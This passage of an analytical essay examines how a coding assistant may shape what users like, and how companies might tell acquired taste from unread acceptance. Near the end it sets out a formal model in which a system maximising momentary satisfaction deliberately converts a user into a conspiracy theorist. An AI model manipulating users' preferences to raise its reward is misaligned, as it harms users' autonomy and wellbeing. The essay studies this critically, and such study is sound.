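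But habits, expectations and tastes probably don't form at the same speed. Someone might learn within days when an assistant is reliable but take a year to start disliking nested conditions. A curve fitted to the first month would capture the expectation and mostly miss the taste. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite a similar case from advertising. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

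Another approach is to learn from earlier experiments. Many companies use a *surrogate index*, which predicts a long-term result from short-term measurements. It relies on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that once we know a person's short-term results, knowing which version they had doesn't help predict their long-term result. *Comparability* means the short-term results predict the long-term one in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

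Surrogacy could easily fail for an assistant. Two programmers might accept the same number of suggestions in their first two weeks, one because the suggestions are good and the other because a new display makes Tab easy to press. The second programmer may later get tired of fixing the results. The same number of early acceptances would then lead to different later outcomes, depending on which version of the assistant the programmer used.

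In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by treating each past experiment as a single data point. Their method finds past experiments whose effects developed like those of a new experiment in its early days, then uses them to predict the new experiment's later effect. On records from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, it predicted effects on day 55 from the first 20 days better than comparable surrogate methods did. It doesn't need surrogacy, but it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. If an assistant's past experiments tested delays and display colours, they may contain nothing similar to a change in coding style.

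Few companies have 196 long experiments to learn from. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. But the experts weren't pessimistic about short tests in general, because effects rarely change direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, which is good enough for many release decisions. It is harder to decide whether acceptance measures what users want, because a prediction that acceptance will rise by eight points doesn't show why it will rise.

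One participant's example applies to training on acceptance. If people who are active after seven days also tend to be active after 60, a company could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, but that figure would then no longer predict activity at 60 days. Similarly, early acceptances may predict satisfaction well only until someone trains a model to produce more of them.

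### Deliberately wrong suggestions

A company could occasionally suggest something wrong to find out how much of a rise in acceptance comes from people who have stopped reading the suggestions. Hutchison and colleagues used occasional unsuitable lines as attention checks in their experiment with 55 students. They built an assistant called Clover, which runs in an ordinary code editor and shows single-line suggestions from Google's Gemini 3 model when the student pauses.

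The students had 15 minutes to get used to Clover and an hour for a standard exercise called the rainfall problem. They failed a check if they accepted the unsuitable line, either with Tab or by typing it out exactly, and didn't immediately change or delete it. Otherwise they passed. Allowing for immediate edits is sensible, because students edited suggestions straight after accepting them about as often as they left them alone.

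Tab acceptance had a correlation of 0.73 with failed checks, while students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26). Failed checks and Tab acceptance were only weakly correlated with how well students did on the exercise, measured by the number of tests their programs passed (−0.17 and −0.10, respectively). Both of these correlations are small enough to be chance in a group of this size.

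The link might be weak because a student who accepts a wrong line, runs the program and fixes the error ten minutes later has failed the check but may still pass every test. Students who ran their code more often did tend to fail more checks. The test scores also varied little between the extremes, since some programs didn't compile and 22 students passed all 26 tests. The checks therefore seem to measure whether people evaluate a suggestion when it appears, not whether they can program.

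They also don't show why someone failed to evaluate a suggestion. If Clover has been right thirty times in a row, accepting the next line after a quick glance may be a reasonable decision rather than a reflex. The study covers one session with one class, in a course that normally prohibits AI tools, so it can't show how attention changes over months.

Combining such checks with Google's design would help with that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the one-day users accept 4% of wrong lines and the three-month users accept 7%. If people who read a wrong line let it through 4% of the time in both groups, then about 3% of the three-month users' responses must be presses of Tab without reading. Such presses also catch ordinary suggestions that people would otherwise have declined. The one-day users decline 67% of those, so the unread presses add about

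```
3% × 67% = 2 points
```

to the acceptance rate. That would explain two of the five points of user learning and leave three for changes in taste, better judgement or different work. The estimate assumes that people are equally likely to press Tab without reading whether the line is right or wrong.

### The cost of showing people bad code

An experiment like this doesn't need many wrong lines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 4% and 7%, the company would need about 900 users in each group, each seeing one wrong line. Users would accept roughly 100 of the 1,800 lines. Testing individuals would take far more wrong lines, because one response is weak evidence about a person. Even under the theorem on forced failures, exposing certain biased users requires a run of failures for each one.

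Still, 100 wrong lines in real programs could do harm. The students were writing an exercise, but our programmer is writing code that refunds customers, who haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. An editor could reduce the danger by removing the line as soon as the user presses Tab and explaining that it was a test. The company would still have its measurement. The explanation would probably make the user more careful afterwards, but this hardly matters if each user is tested only once.

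Making a product worse can also damage people's trust in it. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave people less relevant results. These users worked harder at rephrasing their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* notes that worse results make people search more at first, so a company watching the number of searches could mistake the damage for success. Showing a programmer one wrong line is a much milder change than weeks of bad search results. But a programmer who discovers that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes on purpose may reasonably stop relying on it, and the experiment would then have changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

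Consent is difficult because warning people about a test can spoil it. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students about the unsuitable lines beforehand, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. The students had agreed to be in a study, and they could have earned the same extra credit by doing the exercise without Clover. People using an assistant at work usually have no such board protecting them and may not be free to choose another tool.

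A company could instead ask for volunteers and tell them that the assistant will suggest a few wrong lines over the next month, without saying when. The warning would presumably make them read more carefully than usual, and volunteers may already be more attentive than other users, so the test would presumably underestimate how often people accept suggestions unread. It might still show the difference between new and long-standing users, if the warning affects both groups about equally.

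For some purposes, the company can avoid doing further harm by using mistakes that the assistant makes anyway. It could compare how often the two groups accepted suggestions that soon failed a test. However, a model's natural mistakes tend to look plausible, so even a careful reader might miss them, and many mistakes never cause a test to fail.

To detect a change in taste, the company can offer correct code in the other style, since wrong lines don't help with that. It could show nested conditions to randomly chosen users from both the three-month and one-day groups. If the three-month users declined them more often, that would suggest that the new version had changed what people like. At worst, a user would get a working suggestion in a style they don't care for.

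### Withholding suggestions at random

A still less disruptive option is to withhold the assistant's suggestion of an early return in, say, a random 2% of cases and record what the programmer writes. Unlike the laboratory studies that took an assistant away altogether, this would interrupt normal work only briefly and could continue for months.

Nobody sees a suggestion at these moments, so the company can compare the three-month users directly with people who still have the old version. It would have to run the new model in the background for both groups to pick out the same kinds of moments. Suppose that at these moments the three-month users write early returns 46% of the time and the old version's users 42%. As in the laboratory removal studies, the four-point difference can't come from a reflex to press Tab, but it doesn't have to come from a new taste either.

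A weakness of withholding suggestions briefly is that the programmer knows they will soon resume. The programmer might wait for them, or write an early return so that the next one fits. Withholding suggestions for a whole day would make both less likely, but the programmer would lose a day's help.

Companies already withhold things from people to measure the effects. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook keeps a group of users out of its experiments to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. The experts at the workshop listed the loss of a better experience as one drawback of such experiments. If an assistant already stays silent much of the time, withholding a few more suggestions would mean a few extra seconds of typing for most people. Someone who relies on suggestions because typing hurts would lose more, so people should be able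 to opt out.

Withholding suggestions requires the company to examine code that people wrote themselves, which a log of suggestions and responses needn't contain. Many employers would object to sending that code to an outside company. The editor could instead classify the code on the programmer's computer and send back only whether it was nested or used an early return, though users would still need to know about this.

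## What users say about their own preferences

Asking users would be much simpler than running experiments, but their answers would help only if they know what they prefer and why. A company could ask our programmer which style they prefer and why they now accept so many early returns. In the writing experiments, though, most users of a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them.

### Why people want help with an email

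Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether people know what makes them want an assistant's help. They asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. The study used 16 email requests, covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or new. Each person saw 15 pairs of requests, picked the one in each pair for which they would rather have AI draft the reply, and gave a reason. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

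To work out what the choices revealed, the researchers gave each request a strength, π, chosen so that the probability of picking request i over request j fits

```
P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)
```

Effort had a rank correlation of 0.597 with strength, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet people ranked urgency as the most important feature, with an average rank of 2.06, compared with 2.18 for effort.

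Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. The two average ranks are nearly tied: a gap of 0.12 among 50 people is only six places in total. The survey also asked how much each feature mattered to whether an email was "worth drafting", without mentioning AI, and an urgent email may well be the one most worth answering whether a person or an AI drafts the reply.

People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave for individual choices and in 66% of the accounts they gave afterwards. This increase is weak evidence of faulty memory, because someone who had cited urgency for three of their 15 choices could truthfully include it in a summary of all of them.

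The researchers also compared three sets of weights for predicting the 750 choices.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rankings did worst, but the top and bottom rows differ by only 27 choices out of 750. The top row also turns a near tie between urgency and effort into 40% against 30%, and the weights in the bottom row seem to come from the same choices they predicted. Relying on what people said could therefore reduce accuracy by less than this difference.

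The gap between what people said mattered to them and what they chose varied with how comfortable they were with AI. Among those who rated their comfort at 1 to 3 out of 7, the correlation between stated and revealed importance was −0.55, so the features they called important tended to matter least to their choices. Among those who rated it at 5 to 7, the correlation was 0.09, so their rankings barely predicted their choices. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these groups, but the uncomfortable group's average ranks, exactly 1.00 for urgency and 3.25 for effort, would fit a group of just four people. How often people used AI to write emails made no significant difference, so practice with a tool may not teach people why they use it.

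### When a statement and a choice disagree

Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour, such as which suggestions users accept, instead of asking users what they want. That may help assistants predict behaviour, but an accurate prediction of what people will do, whether from acceptance logs or other behaviour, doesn't show what they want.

Suppose our programmer says they prefer nested conditions but accepts 80% of suggested early returns. If they press Tab by reflex, the statement is the better guide to their taste. If they have come to like early returns without noticing, the acceptances are a better guide. If they still slightly prefer nesting but don't think it's worth retyping the code, both are accurate, because the statement describes the style they like and the acceptances reflect what they will accept to avoid retyping. The disagreement alone doesn't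 show which of these is true.

Lai and colleagues suggest that people overstate urgency because urgent emails are memorable and meeting a deadline sounds more professional than avoiding hard work. These are reasons to distrust what users say they prefer, but there are equally good reasons to doubt that accepting a suggestion shows a preference. The study couldn't have detected those, since its participants made hypothetical choices in a single session and had no chance to form a habit.

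### How writers react to suggestions

People may describe their own behaviour better if they can watch a replay of it. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had prompted to take one side. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed the whole session, stopping at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

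Many of the writers said they began by recalling their own experiences, but once suggestions appeared, they mostly read them and decided whether they agreed. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The standard for accepting was often low. One writer accepted suggestions that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

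The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could always reject a suggestion or edit it later. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. But being able to reject suggestions doesn't give writers a say in which ideas the assistant suggests.

One writer read every suggestion in full for the first four sentences, came to trust the assistant, and then began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". Another described a similar change. Within one short essay, a learned expectation seems to have turned into something like a habit of accepting suggestions, but the log would show only a run of acceptances.

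Suggestions also influenced writers who rejected them. Two writers disagreed with a suggestion and wanted to argue against it, so they wrote about a subject the assistant had raised. Another rejected a suggestion and then wanted to put their own "spin" on it.

These accounts are self-reports, and one of the interviewer's questions, "What did this suggestion make you think?", was worded as if the suggestion had some effect. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed logs from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote essays on the same topic. After cleaning the data, they had 1,291 sessions: 423 with an assistant that favoured social media, 406 with one that was critical of it, and 462 with no assistant. They used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and keeping in touch with friends.

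People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. People without an assistant also paused, but an assistant would have shown them suggestions for only 72 seconds. This fits the interviews, in which people said that reading suggestions had replaced thinking.

The suggested topics also appeared in the essays. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Some of that text was accepted suggestions, so the researchers also counted only the words people typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing anything about it by 3.97, and the odds of typing something about it by 1.65. If 20% of people would have typed something on a topic without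 seeing a suggestion on it, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises that to about 29%.

Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal". Someone already writing about addiction will see more suggestions about it. But each person was randomly assigned an assistant, and the two groups' essays covered noticeably different topics, which is good evidence that the assistants changed the finished essays. Comparing only the text people typed themselves would be a cleaner test of whether the assistants changed that text too. The odds ratio also doesn't separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones. Someone may accept a sentence about addiction and then type their own example. The evidence that people react to suggestions they reject comes mainly from the interviews.

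The assistant was also deliberately one-sided and interrupted often, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary tools. And a person reminded of addiction may write about it without changing their view of social media, although the original experiment found that opinions shifted too.

### Why self-typed text is not a clean record

These results complicate efforts to learn what users really like by ignoring accepted text and studying what they type. Suppose the assistant suggests an early return with a badly chosen variable name. Our programmer rejects it and types an early return with a better name. The log records a rejection, and training on it would make early returns slightly less likely. A researcher who treats hand-typed code as a sign of prior preference would conclude that the programmer already liked early returns. Treating the event either way would be a mistake if the programmer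 had been about to write nested conditions before seeing the suggestion.

Rejecting a suggestion can also strengthen the opposite habit. A programmer who finds the suggested early returns irritating might nest their conditions more consistently than before, much as some of the writers argued back. Code written before the programmer started using the assistant avoids both problems, but code typed with suggestions switched off avoids only the immediate effect.

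### Does choosing something make people like it?

A survey in the programmer's third month would have another problem if accepting early returns had itself made the programmer like them more. Psychologists have studied this possibility since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice* experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*: people are uncomfortable about having given up something good, so they talk themselves into preferring what they chose.

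Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the ratings would move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides extra information about what a person liked all along.

For example, suppose a programmer's liking for nested conditions is always 8 out of 10, and for early returns always 6. Each rating they give is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, they will rate nested conditions one point too low and early returns one point too high, so both get a 7. An experimenter looking for evenly matched items will then pick this pair.

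| Item | True liking | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested conditions (chosen) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Early returns (rejected) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The programmer chooses nested conditions. In the second round, errors are again equally likely to raise or lower a rating, so the ratings average 8 and 6. The chosen item has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, which looks like a two-point shift in favour of the choice. Averaging over many people doesn't remove this apparent shift, because programmers with the opposite taste would produce the same result with the items swapped.

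The size of this artefact depends on how closely choices follow preferences. If people picked the item they liked less a quarter of the time, the average would be

```
0.75 × 2  −  0.25 × 2  =  1 point
```

and if they chose at random, it would be zero. Sagarin and Skowronski made the general version of this point in reply to Chen and Risen, according to *When Flexibility Is Stable*: the more random the choices, the less the objection matters.

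The same mistake can occur when researchers measure a later choice instead of a rating. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50%, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. But a child with fixed preferences who picks sticker A over sticker B must rank A, B and the third sticker, C, in the order ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of the three. If those orders are equally common, such children would take B only 33% of the time.

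### Experiments that remove the artefact

Chen and Risen tested their explanation by changing when people chose. In their first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, as in the usual experiment, and the other half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 places in the second, where the choice couldn't have caused the movement because it hadn't happened yet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

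A second study with 100 students made the choice matter more by promising them the print they picked. The figures were 1.94 places for people who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for people who chose after it. There may therefore be a real effect about as large as the artefact, though the difference narrowly missed significance.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their objection. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) produced the same artefact in simulations of people whose preferences never changed.

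Later researchers looked for designs in which a choice couldn't reveal an existing preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), people rated holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice that their preferences couldn't have guided, and their ratings still changed. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that unpublished failures explained it.

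Choosing probably changes how much people say they like things, but it is less clear how far this extends to what they do later. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between lotteries for real money. A random half saw each of eight target lotteries paired with a plainly worse one, so they chose the target. The other half saw each target paired with a plainly better one, so they rejected it. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people analysed, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

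This doesn't refute the meta-analysis, because the first choices were too easy to cause much dissonance, and lotteries have exact odds and prizes, which makes it harder for people to talk themselves into a preference. Choosing a code style seems more like choosing an art print than choosing a lottery. But a programmer who accepts a suggestion usually hasn't seen the alternative, so neither kind of experiment is a close match.

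The same artefact can arise with assistants. Suppose a company asks new users to rate both styles and asks again three months later. Those who accepted the most early returns now rate them higher than before. This isn't enough to show that accepting them changed people's taste. The company has sorted users by their choices, as in Brehm's experiment, so it should expect some of this increase even if nobody had changed. It could check by asking for two ratings before the assistant makes its first suggestion. If ratings from the users who later accept the most early returns already rise between those two, accepting suggestions can't have caused that rise. The company could also avoid the problem by assigning the style of suggestions at random.

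### Teaching people how to answer

Even a well-timed question can influence the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately influenced people's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training AI systems. People compare pairs of outputs, and software infers a reward from their answers. The software has to assume a rule for how people's answers depend on what they value. Researchers usually look for a rule that better matches how people answer, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer more as a given rule assumes.

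Participants compared short drives through a simple game, in which each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose one path takes three moves, collects two coins and ends three squares further from the goal than it started. Another takes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, so someone who adds up the points so far prefers the first. But the first path leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second, so someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second.

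The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. For both rules, displaying the rule's score beside each path significantly shifted people's answers towards that rule, although nobody told them to use the score. Teaching people to calculate the score had a significant effect too. The mildest method changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording produced a small but significant shift towards adding up points, and the second produced no significant shift. With only nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly encouraged a different one.

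Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what they valued. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers had taught everybody what each coin and move was worth. Our programmer has no such list of points for code styles, and may have had no settled view until someone asked. If the programmer picks early returns when asked "Which version is easier to follow?" and nested conditions when asked "Which version shows the structure better?", we have no agreed score for judging which answer is closer to their own preference.

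A taught way of answering can also carry over to new questions. Ten people who had learned to add up points in the delivery game still leaned towards that rule in a different game with different rewards. The training in judging decisions didn't carry over, perhaps because it was more tiring. A company that keeps asking users whether its suggestions are "concise" could similarly teach them to judge code by its length, so their later answers would partly reflect the survey.

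## Whether a taught preference should count for less

Even if a company knew why every user accepted every suggestion, it would still have to decide which acceptances to reward. For example, three programmers who used to write nested conditions might now accept nearly every early return the assistant suggests.

One programmer's refund program sometimes crashed because they forgot to handle missing orders. The assistant's suggested early returns taught them to check for missing orders first, and the crashes stopped (the *safer idiom*). A second programmer presses Tab as soon as grey text appears, without reading it (the *unread acceptance*). A third reads every suggestion and works on code where early returns and the alternative do equally well, but has come to like early returns only because the assistant never offers anything else (the *familiar style*).

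### Earlier or later

One view is that a user's original preference should be the standard. A company then seems to gain nothing by changing the user's taste. But the programmer disliked the safer idiom as much as the familiar style in the first week, so this view rejects both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more worrying example. A therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants at the start, then sticks to it. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

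A defender could reply that the programmer always wanted fewer crashes and used nesting only as a way to get them. This justifies the safer idiom, but it requires the company to know what people want the code for, and records of accepted suggestions don't include that.

The opposite view is that experience improves preferences, so the later one should count. Paul and Sunstein apply a similar view to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. The safer idiom passes this test, but so does the familiar style, and so would any other style that an assistant could get people to like. If programmers come to like whatever they see most, their later approval gives the company no reason to offer one style over another.

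The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation. He suggests a stricter rule of thumb, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The safer idiom could still pass, because someone who dislikes how early returns look may welcome a lesson that prevents crashes. The familiar style passes only if the programmer would have been happy, in the first week, for repetition to change their taste.

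Economists face a similar dispute when someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) notes that some people trust the advance choice because temptation hasn't distorted it, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. The paper concludes that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Asking the person which choice should count doesn't resolve it either, because the answer may depend on when they are asked. A programmer asked in the first week can only give the preference they have then, and by the third month their answer may reflect three months of suggestions.

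### How the preference was formed

Perhaps whether a preference came before or after a suggestion matters less than how it formed. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfying wants matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, because it no longer wants them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its opinion can hardly justify keeping them from it. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

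According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's idea of sour grapes covers only an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable. A preference for the familiar style doesn't quite fit, because a programmer whose assistant always suggests early returns can still type nested conditions. The idea fits better if the programmer got tired of retyping suggestions and then decided that nesting was ugly anyway. Elster's argument still applies to the company. If it offered only one style, it can't justify that decision by pointing out that its users now like the style.

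*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) offers a more general test. Its first condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The test also requires that nothing was preventing the person from reflecting, and that they were at least minimally rational.

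The preference for the safer idiom easily passes this test. Whether the preference for the familiar style passes depends on how the programmer would have reacted on noticing that repetition was changing their taste. A programmer who would not have minded and one who would have switched the assistant off could have the same taste today and identical logs, but only the first would have an autonomous preference.

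Christman argues against looking only at what people think now. Robert Young proposed asking whether someone still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from, but Christman replies that strong enough conditioning could also produce that identification, or a perfectly coherent set of desires. Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that people who deliberately reshape their desires end up with coherent preferences, unlike the fox. Christman's reply limits what we can conclude from this, because the programmer who likes the familiar style may have entirely coherent tastes whether or not the assistant formed them in an acceptable way.

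An unusual process is not always a bad one either. Christman argues that for any process said to undermine autonomy, we can imagine someone who freely wants their choices formed that way. For example, a junior programmer might choose an assistant specifically to learn its style.

The history of a desire matters less when a programmer accepts a suggestion without reading it, because the programmer may not have acquired a new desire at all. *Beyond History* credits Mele with the point that full autonomy also concerns whether people keep an attitude and how it influences their behaviour. This programmer may still have an entirely autonomous preference for nesting, but it has no influence on what ends up in the file.

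### Choices made under suspect conditions

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge what is good for people without looking for a true preference behind their choices. Roughly, they count one option as better for someone than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice reverses when conditions such as the time of day or the default option change, they leave the two options unranked.

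This leaves many options unranked, so they propose ignoring choices people make while misperceiving their options. People may overlook an option, forget a relevant fact or wrongly predict the consequences. Evidence of such mistakes has to come from outside the choices themselves, such as from a simple test of what the person knew.

One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples closely resembles accepting a suggestion without reading it. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We shouldn't conclude from this that they want to be hit by a car, or that a programmer likes a line that counts in the wrong direction because they accepted it, as some students did in the experiment with unsuitable suggestions. For Bernheim and Rangel, though, a choice is a mistake only if the person's other, better-informed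 choices contradict it. If the programmer would have accepted the same line after reading it, the unread acceptance did no harm, but the company still can't learn the programmer's taste from it.

With the safer idiom, the suspect choices are the first-week rejections, which the programmer made without foreseeing the crashes. Ignoring them leaves only the later acceptances, which supports the later preference without assuming that later preferences are generally better.

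With the familiar style, the programmer understood both options all along, so neither the early rejections nor the later acceptances are suspect. Because they conflict, they don't establish which style the programmer prefers. A company could go wrong by favoring the style chosen more often. Bernheim and Rangel warn that frequency depends on what one counts, and that people may decide best in a rare situation. For example, one careful choice between two finished functions could be better evidence than many hurried acceptances.

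### There may be nothing underneath

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors that hide a consistent preference, which they then try to reconstruct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that these economists are imagining a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us which figure is wrong, or whether there is a correct one.

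They also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose Joe gains Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He now knows exactly how the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for weighing the two. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, Joe makes no error by choosing whichever is more prominent, so removing every flaw in his reasoning doesn't necessarily uncover a fixed preference.

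A programmer with perfect judgement might find the two styles equally good and choose the familiar one. The company would then have no hidden preference for nesting to restore. Infante and colleagues accept, however, that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy. Writing code that crashes is much the same, so the safer idiom is a different case from the familiar style.

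Paul Slovic, a psychologist, similarly claims that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. Sunstein and Thaler, whom Infante and colleagues quote, say the cafeteria's customers have no firm preferences before someone arranges the food. If our programmer had never thought about nesting, we can still ask what they would have chosen without the assistant, but the answer might depend on how we presented the options. If it does, it is hard to see why it should overrule what they think now. Someone who had argued for nesting for years would have a stronger complaint about the assistant's influence.

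Infante and colleagues regard Bernheim and Rangel's proposal as similar to the approach they criticise. I think this is only partly fair, because Bernheim and Rangel don't appeal to hidden preferences and are willing to leave options unranked. The criticism is more damaging to a company that hopes to remove everything the assistant taught and train on what remains. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) argues that economists can defend purification without an inner rational agent if they focus on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. But a person's attitudes could fit together equally well whichever coding style they preferred.

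### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues show how these disagreements affect the design of AI systems. They start with a standard model in which a system observes a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. They then add θ, which represents everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function:

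```
R_θ(s, a, s′)
```

The system's actions can change θ as well as s. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every θ the person could end up with.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

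| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Over three rounds, the totals are

```
do nothing:                 10 +  10 +  10  =   30
show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100  =  100
```

The system therefore converts him, although the original Bob would have scored those three rounds at −300. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can go wrong.

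| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It converts Bob if there are enough rounds to repay the initial loss |
| Satisfaction as judged by the final person | It can convert Bob even in one round, because his earlier view doesn't count |
| Satisfaction as judged by the initial person | It can lock people into old views, or make them unhappy by pursuing old goals |
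| Satisfaction as judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next action only | It ignores later costs, such as the distrust that clickbait causes |
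| Satisfaction as judged by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the right set, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| The best policy that no possible version of the person rates below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging by a user's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the user will keep them. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it.

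The last objective is the researchers' own proposal and generalises Pettigrew's rule. A policy is acceptable only if

```
expected total under policy ≥ expected total under inaction,  for every reachable θ
```

This can be too cautious. Suppose the programmer at first scores a nested suggestion +1, silence 0 and an early return −1. After being converted to early returns, the programmer swaps the scores for the two styles. Any policy that beats silence by one set of scores does worse than silence by the other, so the assistant has nothing useful to offer.

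A better formula might not help, as a second example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once energised she is glad of it. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, even though many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. The safer idiom and the familiar style could also have the same numbers, with early dislike followed by later approval. So even a company that perfectly predicted how users' ratings would change would need to know what caused the change.

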